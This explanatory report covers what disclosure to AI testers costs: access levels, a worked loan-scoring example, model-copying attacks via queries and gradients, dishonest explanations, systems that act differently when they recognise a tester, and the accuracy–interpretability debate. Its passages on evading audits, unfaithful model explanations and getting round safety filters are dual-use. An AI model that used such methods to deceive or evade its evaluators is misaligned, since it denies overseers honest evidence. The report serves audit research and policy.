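# What Transparency for Testing Costs in AI: Security, Accuracy, Trade Secrets and Understanding

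## What testers need to see, and the four things disclosure can cost

Testing and evaluating an AI system means checking what it does and how well it does it, before or during its use. *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the aim as finding out how far a product or service meets defined objectives. A hospital may want to know how many tumours a scanning program misses, and a government may want to know whether a chatbot will help someone plan a cyberattack. NIST warns that many findings will be probabilistic and that they go out of date as the systems and their surroundings change.

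Outsiders cannot settle such questions by reading the program, as they sometimes can with ordinary software. Most current AI systems get their behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but a large model has billions of them, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the model will do. Testers have to try the system out or examine its insides with special tools. For both, they depend on the developer, the company or body that built the system and controls access to it.

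Developers test their own systems and have full access to them. Customers check whether a product suits their purpose, regulators check whether it complies with the law, and independent testers (academics, non-profit groups, auditing firms) check on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. A developer knows the model but often not what its eventual users do with it, as NIST points out, while users know the setting but lack the technical insight. The main argument for bringing in outsiders is that developers have a commercial interest in the result. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations of the most advanced models have given testers no access to the developers'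 live internal systems.

### Four levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort the possible arrangements into four levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, nothing else | Does the chatbot explain how to make a poison when a user asks? |
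| Grey-box | Also sees some intermediate information, such as the probabilities behind an output | How close did the chatbot come to giving an answer that it refused to give? |
| White-box | Can inspect the weights and the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output) | Does the model pick up a user's politics, so that it could flatter them? |
| Outside-the-box | Can see documents, training data, source code, logs or staff | Did the developer train the model on abusive images without noticing? |

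The question about politics comes from Casper and colleagues, whose reasoning explains why testers want more than black-box access. A tester who can only chat with the model can check its answers for flattery, but if none turns up, the tester must still guess about questions that weren't tried. A white-box tester can train a small program to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program's predictions fail, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics, though such methods are still imperfect.

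A tester may have outside-the-box access, such as the training data, but no way to run the model, so this access is not a fourth level above the other three. Writers also define the levels differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means the logs and prompts available to a business that has bought in someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. Testers in two "grey-box" studies may therefore have had quite different access.

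Testers can also study a model closely without being able to take it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. Even deep access can be too short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time and background information as separate from access to the model, and notes that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of each extra level of access and found that it depends on the task.

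### A loan model with ten inputs

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model that takes ten inputs: income, existing debts, the size of the loan, its length, years in the current job, recent missed payments, the age of the applicant's oldest account, the share of available credit in use, home ownership, and whether the applicant lives in a district that the lender has flagged for heavy losses. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the ten results to a constant. It then converts the sum *s* into a probability of repayment:

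*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

The lender approves anyone with a probability of 80% or more. The whole model is ten weights and the constant *b*, eleven numbers in all. The weight on the flagged district is −0.9. A tester suspects that the district is standing in for ethnicity, which the lender never asks about, and wants to know how much the district matters.

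With black-box access, the tester submits pairs of invented applicants who match in everything except the district. For an applicant whose sum is 2.4 in an ordinary district, the model gives a 92% chance of repayment there and 82% in the flagged district. The lender approves both applications, so the tester sees no difference. For an applicant with a sum of 2.0, the figures are 88% and 75%, and the lender rejects the application from the flagged district. The district changes the decision only for people who would score between 80% and about 91% in an ordinary district, a band that a patient tester will find but has to search for.

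With grey-box access, the first pair is enough, because the tester sees scores of 92% and 82% where the black-box tester saw two approvals. Grey-box access also comes in degrees. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats the decision, the score and the raw value behind the score (here, *s*) as separate kinds of access.

A white-box tester can read the district's weight, −0.9, and so knows that the district lowers every flagged applicant's sum by the same amount, including applicants nobody has tested. The tester can be certain of this because the model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how an input leads to an output. A large neural network may have no single weight that stands for the district, and the tester would need indirect tools like those Casper and colleagues describe.

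None of this explains why the weight is −0.9. To find out, the tester needs information from outside the model. The lender's files might show that the losses came from one factory closure fifteen years ago, or that branch staff routinely overrule the score. The tester may also need to know the ethnicity of real applicants, which is not among the ten inputs. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, uses loans as its example of how checking for discrimination may require applicants' personal data. In that case disclosure also reduces the privacy of the applicants, who have no say in the arrangement between lender and tester.

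### Four claimed conflicts

Developers and some researchers argue that this kind of openness has drawbacks. Their claims differ considerably in what those drawbacks are and who would bear them.

**Security.** Information that helps a tester find a failure may also help an attacker cause one. Someone with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output and use this to find an input that makes the model fail, whereas a black-box attacker has to search for one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, began as attacks on models whose weights anyone could download. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who examine a developer's safety filters also learn how to get around them. In the loan case, an applicant who knew the eleven numbers could work out the smallest lie about income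 that would turn a refusal into an approval. Black-box access carries some of the same risk. Goyal and colleagues list ways people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and defeat safeguards.

**Accuracy.** Transparency may reduce the accuracy of a model's predictions or of the scores used to measure its performance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) says organisations might have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability. If the lender replaced its eleven numbers with a network of a million weights, the network might predict defaults better, for instance by giving heavy debts less weight for people in long-held jobs, but no loan officer could follow it. If a tester publishes the questions and answers of a test, they may end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. Scores then rise whether or not the models have improved.

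**Trade secrets.** A trade secret is information that the law protects because it is valuable, not generally known, and kept secret by reasonable steps. *Trade Secrets*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), lists source code as an example, and the definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers "programs, or codes". The objection to disclosure, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts it, is that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. But showing a secret to someone under a confidentiality agreement does not necessarily end its protection, and WIPO counts such agreements among the reasonable steps. Trade secret law also does not protect the owner against a rival who reaches the same result by independent work or reverse engineering. WIPO's *Trade secrets and digital objects* gives the example of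 a software company that lets a research partner see selected energy data but never the algorithm. This arrangement suits joint research better than testing, where the algorithm is often what the auditor needs to examine.

**Understanding.** Disclosure can mislead the person who receives it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output given afterwards, by a separate method or by the model itself. The lender might use a second program to write "too many missed payments" on a refusal letter. The explanation is faithful if missed payments caused the refusal. If the district caused it, the explanation leaves the applicant with a worse idea of what happened. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the reasons language models give for their answers tend not to be faithful, and that a dishonest operator can exploit explanation methods to make harmful decisions look innocent. NIST notes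 that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to establish any of those things about an opaque one.

### Who receives it, and what they receive

The harm from disclosure depends on who receives the information, and arguments about it often go wrong by ignoring this. Giving the lender's eleven numbers to a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement does almost no harm. The same numbers would be valuable to a rival bank, and any dishonest applicant could use them if they were published on a website.

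A bound tester works under terms the developer can enforce, sometimes on the developer's own premises or machines. Even so, Charnock and colleagues point out that a person who tests for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk of this, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

A regulator may have the legal power to demand information that a private tester can only request. It can usually keep that information confidential, but public bodies also have duties of openness. When NIST invited comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it warned that every comment could be released under the Freedom of Information Act and asked people to leave out proprietary information. Inspectors' files often have better protection than comments in a consultation like this one,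 but a developer still has reason to ask what happens to a document after a government office receives it.

Published information is available to attackers and competitors, and nobody can withdraw it. It is also available to the people the system affects and to researchers no developer would have invited. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which company boards, and in some cases regulators, get full audit reports and everyone else gets a summarised or redacted version. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) want developers to publish more and outsiders to check it, under the motto "trust but verify".

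Disclosing a system is different from disclosing a test. The lender could publish its whole model and still be tested fairly if the tester kept the test applicants private. But if the lender knew which 500 applicants the regulator was going to submit, it could pass unfairly even with its model kept secret. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. Testers therefore need to keep their test cases secret. NIST has set up a programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that runs volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed-off environment. Hiding the data makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't justify a developer keeping its model secret.

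### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical proofs give the firmest but narrowest results on these conflicts. A proof that someone can recover a model from its answers holds for every model that fits the assumptions, but these may include access to exact probabilities, which few lenders give out. Accuracy comparisons measure the gap between readable and unreadable models on particular data, but the results also depend on how hard the researchers worked on the readable model.

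Attack experiments can show that a leak is possible and roughly what resources it takes. A failed attack proves much less, because somebody may find a better one later. To show that contamination has raised scores on a published test, researchers need a fresh test of equal difficulty, which is hard to make. Studies of explanations have to measure whether people predict a model's behaviour or catch its mistakes, since people who feel better informed may be wrong. Even then, results from volunteers who judge invented loans for an hour may not apply to loan officers.

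Court cases and inspections of commercial products involve real code and real stakes, but they are a biased sample of disputes that somebody thought worth pursuing. Reports from testers inside AI companies come closest to the systems that matter most, though the developer may have chosen the questions and removed parts of the answer. Laws show what legislators decided to require, which is weak evidence of whether the requirement works. A method for testing without full disclosure may work on a small model but be too slow for a large one.

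## What theory proves about access, copying and cheating

Suppose the lender keeps its eleven numbers secret but lets outsiders submit invented applicants and see the scores. With a model this small, outsiders can work out all eleven numbers from those scores.

### Copying a model from its answers

The lender turns a sum *s* into a probability *p*, and anyone can reverse that step:

*s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

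A score of 91.68%, for example, means that *s* is 2.4. The outsider made up the applicant and so knows all ten inputs. The only unknowns are the constant and the weights:

*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀ = 2.4

Each applicant supplies one equation of this kind, and eleven unknowns need eleven equations. The easiest way is to start with an applicant who has zero for every input, whose sum is *b*. Ten more applicants follow, each with a one for a different input and zeros for the rest. Subtracting *b* from each of their sums gives the ten weights. Other sets of eleven applicants work too, provided their equations are independent, meaning that none can be derived from the others. Eleven applicants with the same income would not work, because their sums would not show the effect of income separately from the constant.

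Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, give this argument for any logistic regression, which is the type of model the lender uses. An attacker needs only *d* + 1 queries to copy a model with *d* inputs, and can send them all in one batch. The researchers tried this on models they had trained on public data. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, a typical copy would have cost under ten cents. The price doesn't depend on how much data went into the model, so an attacker could copy a model built on years of loan records just as cheaply.

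Yes/no answers make copying much slower. An approval shows only that the applicant's sum is at least 1.386, the value that corresponds to 80%. To get an equation, the outsider has to find an applicant whose sum is almost exactly 1.386, for instance by taking someone the lender refuses, raising their income until the lender approves, and then repeatedly halving the gap between the refused and approved incomes. Finding the income at which the decision changes, to the nearest pound in a range of 100,000, takes 17 queries. The outsider needs ten such points, or around 170 queries in total.

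Even then, the outsider won't know all eleven numbers. If the lender doubled every weight and the distance between *b* and 1.386, every decision would stay the same. Yes/no answers can therefore reveal the weights' relative sizes but never their actual sizes. That is enough to predict every approval and refusal, though not the probabilities behind them. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, an older method that uses only yes/no answers needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as solving the equations did. A rougher method matched more than 99% of decisions after 827 queries.

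The eleven-query result requires that the outsider know the model's type and inputs, be free to invent applicants, and receive honest and precise probabilities. If the lender rounds to whole percentages, the 92% and 82% from the earlier example give a district weight of −0.93 instead of −0.9, and a reported 99% could stand for any sum between about 4.2 and 5.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found, for a related type of model, that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only decisions.

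A neural network's equations, however, can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to search for parameter values that fit, and the search may settle on the wrong ones. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time, but no theorem guarantees this. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a commercial language model such attacks can copy.

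But a lender with a model like this one gains nothing by hiding the weights from an auditor if it gives exact scores to anyone who asks.

### Explanations can give away more than scores

Some explanation methods report a gradient, a list that shows how quickly the output would change if each input rose slightly. In the loan model, the entry for input *i* is

*wᵢ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

An outsider who also sees *p* can recover each weight by dividing its entry by *p*(1 − *p*). For the applicant with a score of 91.68%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0763 and the district's entry is −0.0686, which gives a weight of −0.9. The other nine weights come from the same list, and the applicant's sum then gives the constant. The outsider therefore needs only one applicant with an explanation, compared with eleven without explanations.

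*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a linear image classifier with 784 inputs and no constant term. Copying it takes 784 ordinary queries, or one query that returns both the output and the gradient.

They also prove a result for neural networks with one hidden layer of *h* units, where each unit switches on when a weighted sum of the inputs is positive and otherwise contributes nothing. As long as the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of possible inputs and looks for places where the gradient jumps. A jump means that a unit has switched, and the difference between the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights, except for their sign. More queries settle the signs. The total number of queries grows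 roughly as *h* log *h*, however many inputs the network has. An attacker who sees only outputs can use the same method by estimating each gradient, but this multiplies the number of queries by about the number of inputs.

The proof requires exact gradients and a single hidden layer whose units have linearly independent weights, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. For other networks, Milli and colleagues relied on experiments. They needed 10 queries with gradients to copy a handwritten-digit classifier to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 without. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do to make them easier to read, gave practically no protection against copying.

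None of this applies to a refusal letter that says "too many missed payments". Such an explanation reveals very little about the model and is also much harder to check.

### False reasons and substitute models

So far we have assumed that the lender answers honestly. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) ask what happens if it doesn't. They compare a dishonest company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but says it was because of their shoes.

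Suppose the lender wants to conceal that it uses the district. When it refuses someone, it can invent a second model that ignores the district but refuses the same person, and then explain that model instead. Such a model always exists, because exactly half of all possible yes/no models that ignore the district refuse any given applicant. This is because reversing every answer turns a model that approves the person into one that refuses them. The applicant can confirm that they missed some payments and that the lender refused them, but they can't confirm that the lender refuses everybody else with the same record, so a single explanation can never expose the lie.

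Two applicants can show that the lender's model uses the district if they differ only in district and the lender approves just one of them. No model that ignores the district could have made both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair. The earlier applicant with a sum of 2.0 belongs to such a pair, and the applicant with a sum of 2.4 does not. If the district ever changes a decision, at least one incoherent pair exists, but a tester can be certain of finding it only by trying every possible input.

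In practice, a tester who tries random pairs can find serious discrimination based on the hidden input fairly easily, but can miss a slight bias even after a long search. The flagged district can only lower a score, so the chance that a random pair is incoherent equals the gap between the approval rates for the same people in the two kinds of district. If the rates are 50% and 40%, a tester who tries 44 pairs has a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. If they are 50% and 49%, the tester needs 459 pairs for the same chance.

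Le Merrer and Trédan tried the search on 30 small neural networks trained on records of German bank customers. They swapped sensitive details between real profiles and counted how often the decision changed. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status together changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They put the number of pairs needed to find a changed decision with 99% confidence at 160 in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Calculating from the average rates alone gives about 107 and 1,704. An ordinary applicant will not manage that many tests, but a tester with an automated connection could, unless the lender limits queries. The tester also has to know every input the lender uses, and people who deal with a large online platform generally don't.

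A lender that can recognise testers can cheat more simply, by using the biased model for customers and a clean one for the tester. The tester's records will then be identical to those an honest lender would have produced with the clean model. Whatever rule the tester uses, it must reach the same verdict on both lenders, so it will either clear the cheat or condemn the honest lender. Extra queries don't help, because the clean model answers those as well. This argument is separate from the proof about false reasons, and in one respect this kind of cheating is harder to detect, since a lender that lies only about its reasons still leaves incoherent pairs to find.

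The scheme works only if the lender can recognise the tester. A search for incoherent pairs makes the tester easy to recognise, because it produces a long run of nearly identical applicants. To avoid this, testers can spread their queries over many accounts or collect the decisions that real customers received. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, and mention researchers who used 43 Uber accounts to study the company's pricing. White-box access doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the lender could hand over eleven harmless numbers and keep using different ones. The tester needs proof that the model being examined is the one used for customers, so Le Merrer and Trédan also consider cryptographic remedies.

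### When inspection exposes the inspected

If outputs are not enough, the tester needs more access, and the developer may have honest reasons to object. Political scientists have studied this problem between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons when an arms race costs both of them money.

In their model, one state could build new weapons and the other wants to stop it. They can agree that the first state will not arm and that the second will reward it with a better settlement of whatever they are disputing. The first state will keep its word if

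δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state gains *G* compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed. On the left, *S* is the benefit that the two states share by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the reward for complying cannot exceed it. A state that cheats loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitor detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts future benefits, which states value less than present ones.

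The inequality sets a minimum value for τ. If spies and satellites can reach that minimum, the states need no inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let in inspectors, who would also learn things about its bases and defences that would help the other state in a war. Beyond a certain level of openness, the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the agreement. So τ also has a maximum, and if the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states could always reach a deal.

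Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several historical cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, which would have required inspections. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. One of the offices that inspectors needed to examine was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles, partly because the Americans had devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of permitted ones. These cases are good evidence that the trade-off exists but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome, since Coe and Vaynman selected them.

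AI companies differ from these states in ways that affect the result. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspector is also the potential attacker, whereas an auditor has no loan business and nothing to gain from ruining the lender. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor who reports only whether a state has complied, which they think would remove the trade-off in principle if both sides trusted the monitor. States struggle to find such a monitor, but companies hire auditors all the time. An auditor could still leak, though a contract can reduce that risk. The original problem returns when the inspector is a rival, for instance if a government wants to test a foreign developer's model or two governments want to check each other's AI projects.

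Companies are also subject to enforceable laws. The model allows only agreements that both sides would rather keep than break, because no court can make a state keep an arms agreement. But a regulator can fine a developer that shuts out its inspectors, and a developer can sue a tester who leaks. Such penalties can sustain agreements that would fail between states.

A third difference makes agreement less likely. Both states suffer if they fail to agree, but a developer that turns away an outside tester may lose nothing. In the model, *S* may be zero for voluntary testing, so even harmless inspections might not be enough to produce a deal. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that disclosure would be dangerous. It also doesn't prove that the company is hiding a fault, and American officials were wrong to draw that kind of conclusion about Iraq.

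The theory's account of what makes inspection risky carries over best. Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger grows when other secrets lie close to what is being inspected, and when forbidden activity looks like permitted activity, so that inspectors have to look harder. The second condition is common because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. The first varies a great deal between AI systems. In the loan model, the evidence and the secret are the same eleven numbers, so nobody can inspect one without seeing the other. But testing whether a large language model explains how to make a poison need not reveal anything useful about its weights. A developer that cites its trade secrets should be able to say which secret a given test would expose, and whether something like the missile sensor could prevent that.

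### Announcing how often the auditor will look

Testers also have secrets, including how closely they plan to look. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares an auditor who keeps this secret with one who announces it.

Their example is a company that has to remove people's data from a trained model when they ask. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so the company uses an approximate method and chooses how thorough to be. The number ε measures what is left behind, with zero meaning complete removal. More thorough removal does more damage to the model, and the loss is proportional to 1/ε. The auditor runs *m* tests at a cost of *c* each and imposes a fine *p* if any of them finds traces of the data. In the simplest version, the probability of a fine is

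1 − e^(−*m*ε)

If the auditor keeps *m* secret, the number of tests it chooses cannot influence the company. It therefore does best to take ε as given and add tests until another one would cost more than it brings in through fines, which happens at *m* = ln(*p*ε/*c*)/ε. With a fine of 20, a cost of 1 per test and an ε of 0.1, the auditor runs about seven tests and has a 50% chance of imposing the fine.

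If the auditor first announces *m*, the number of tests, a larger *m* will make the company delete more thoroughly. The auditor can take this into account when it chooses *m*. Announcing cannot leave it worse off, because it could always announce the number it would have used in secret, and the company would then behave as before. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor does better by announcing, whatever weight it gives to money and to deletion.

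The auditor can do better by announcing its tests even when the company deletes less data. Its payoff counts fines as a gain, and the cost of testing and any data left in the model as losses. If it cares mostly about deletion, it will announce more tests than it would have run in secret, and the company will delete more. If it gives enough weight to money, it will announce fewer, so the company will delete less while the auditor saves on testing and collects more in fines. Lin and colleagues call this more cost-effective, but the people who asked for deletion would probably disagree.

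In their simulations, announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 562.69% and the company's by up to 41.25%. The gains were largest when people had asked to delete only a small share of the data. In that range the secret auditor earns almost nothing, so even a small gain is a large percentage. For example, with 0.5% of the data to delete and a fine of 20, expected fines in the simplest version of the model are about 0.95, barely above testing costs of about 0.93. The simulations also provide little evidence about how real regulators or companies behave, because the researchers used a small model that reads handwritten digits to estimate how much deletion harms accuracy, and calculated the rest.

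Announcing the number of tests in advance has an advantage only if the company believes the auditor will keep to it. Once the company has chosen ε, the auditor would gain by switching to a different number, and if the company expects that, the announcement has no effect. A regulator whose inspection schedule is fixed by law can make a credible promise more easily than an agency whose budget changes every year. The analysis also assumes that both sides know exactly how deletion harms accuracy and that the tests are independent, although Lin and colleagues accept that repeated tests of one model may share the same errors. Under the formula, any ε above zero carries some chance of a fine, so a company can be fined even if it has deleted as thoroughly as the auditor would have ordered.

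The auditor in this model announces only the number of tests, so the result gives no reason to publish the test cases as well.

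## Comparisons of accuracy between models people can read and models they cannot

A lender that keeps its model of eleven readable numbers instead of switching to a network with a million weights may lose some accuracy. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how often this happens, partly because they work with different kinds of data.

### Origins of the claim

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the claim its best-known form. Breiman was a statistician who had helped develop decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of yes/no questions. A tree for loans might check whether the applicant has missed a payment, and then whether their debts exceed half their income. People can follow such a model easily. When Breiman showed some Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, one judge told another that it confirmed a suspicion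 about a slow district.

Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He then combined 50 or 100 trees, each grown with some randomness, and let them vote on the answer. He gave this "random forest" an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets tested. For recognising letters, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%, but for predicting diabetes it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman concluded that accuracy generally requires complex models, and advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

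Fifteen years later, the US military's research agency, DARPA, turned the claim into a chart. Gunning (2016) presented it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for researchers who might apply for funding. It plots kinds of model by accuracy and explainability, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. The chart was not based on data, though many people have taken it for a finding. The slides label one axis "Explainability (notional)", and Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call a later version "a notional graph". They did believe that accuracy and explainability conflict, and the programme aimed to reduce that conflict.

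### Rudin's reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known opponent of the view that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She calls it a "myth" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main claim is that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on properly prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something meaningful, such as age or income.

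She also thinks people have made the comparison unfairly. Breiman's single trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks one question at a time and never checks whether a different set of questions would have worked better. Modern algorithms can search for the best small model directly by minimising

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This is a hard computing problem that was mostly out of reach in 2001. CART's poor results therefore don't show that every readable tree predicts poorly, but nobody has shown that a small tree can match the forest at recognizing letters.

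Rudin adds that readable models help people find mistakes in the data, a benefit that comparisons on fixed data leave out. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Her team gained more by reading the models, noticing what looked wrong and correcting the data.

Rudin's most quoted example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She compares the program, which takes more than 130 factors as input, with a list of three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. Experts designed COMPAS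 by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if the company published it, so the result is weaker evidence against complex models than it first appears. It suggests that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate, but it doesn't test a neural network.

The evidence from credit scoring is more relevant to our lender. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls a reply to Breiman by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 the same company, by then called FICO, held a competition in which entrants had to build an unreadable model of credit defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted just as well, and one she had helped build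 won a prize. Rudin is not neutral, because these results support her own theory, but Hoadley had no stake in it.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Breiman himself had noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. An analyst choosing five of 30 variables has about 140,000 options, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1% of the lowest. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman used it to criticise statisticians who treated one well-fitting model as the truth, while Rudin and her colleagues use it to argue that a simple model is probably among those that fit well.

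Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model *f* in some collection for which

error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Error here means error on the training data, and θ is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time.

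If a large set has a complex model in its middle, every model close enough to that one is also in the set. If every complex model also has a simple counterpart that gives nearly the same answers, then the counterpart of the model in the middle is close enough to be in the set too. For instance, the lender's network might have learned a smooth curve for how debt affects repayment, and a scorecard with five debt bands might follow the curve closely enough to make almost the same decisions.

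Chance makes large sets of nearly equally accurate models more likely. Two applicants with identical records may have different outcomes because one of them later falls ill, and no model can predict this from the ten inputs. Suppose one model would have been wrong about 5% of applicants and a simpler one about 10%, but 30% of the outcomes are then reversed at random. A prediction is now wrong if it would have been right but the outcome was reversed, or if it would have been wrong and the outcome was not reversed. The error rates become 32% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two, and the simpler model, which would have been clearly worse, is nearly as good.

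*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a second effect. Chance makes complex models fit quirks of the training data that don't recur, so they do worse on new cases. A careful analyst notices this and switches to a simpler collection of models, a larger fraction of which are good. Semenova and colleagues found that simpler collections had larger fractions of good models in 19 datasets. When they added random errors to the outcomes in four real datasets, the standard method for setting a decision tree's size produced smaller trees.

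The argument assumes that outcomes involve enough chance and that simple models can imitate complex ones. Rudin accepts that the first assumption often fails for images and language. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so no random variation hides the difference between a good model and a slightly worse one. The second assumption fails if the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, as the identity of a photographed object depends on thousands of pixels. There could then be millions of good models, none of them simple. Rudin says only that a large set of good models "probably" contains readable ones.

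Even when a simple model exists, it may also be hard to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". Rudin also counts any model that would fit on an index card as simple, including models with curves. The lender's model is simpler than that, because each weight has the same effect however large the input already is. It could be less accurate than a neural network even if some other readable model would not be.

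### Results on the same data

The best-documented comparison comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained several models on 9,847 of the patients to predict who would die, then tested the models on the rest. Their readable model adds up a score for each of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature, and for each of ten pairs of facts. Each score can be shown as a curve or a coloured grid, so a doctor can inspect the whole model in 56 pictures.

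The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. A random forest scored 0.846, and an ordinary logistic regression, the type of model the lender uses, scored 0.843. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the boosted trees scored almost the same, at 0.783 and 0.784. Logistic regression scored 0.752, so choosing the simplest readable model would have reduced accuracy more than on the first task.

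Other comparisons find small gaps that usually favour the unreadable models. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and to estimate house prices in King County, Washington. Readable and unreadable models performed similarly on general measures of accuracy. But a school may have enough tutors for only a quarter of its students, so the researchers also measured how many of the 25% ranked most at risk needed help, and used an equivalent measure for houses. The unreadable models did better on this measure. A school would care more about this result than about average accuracy, because the average includes many students it would never have considered for tutoring.

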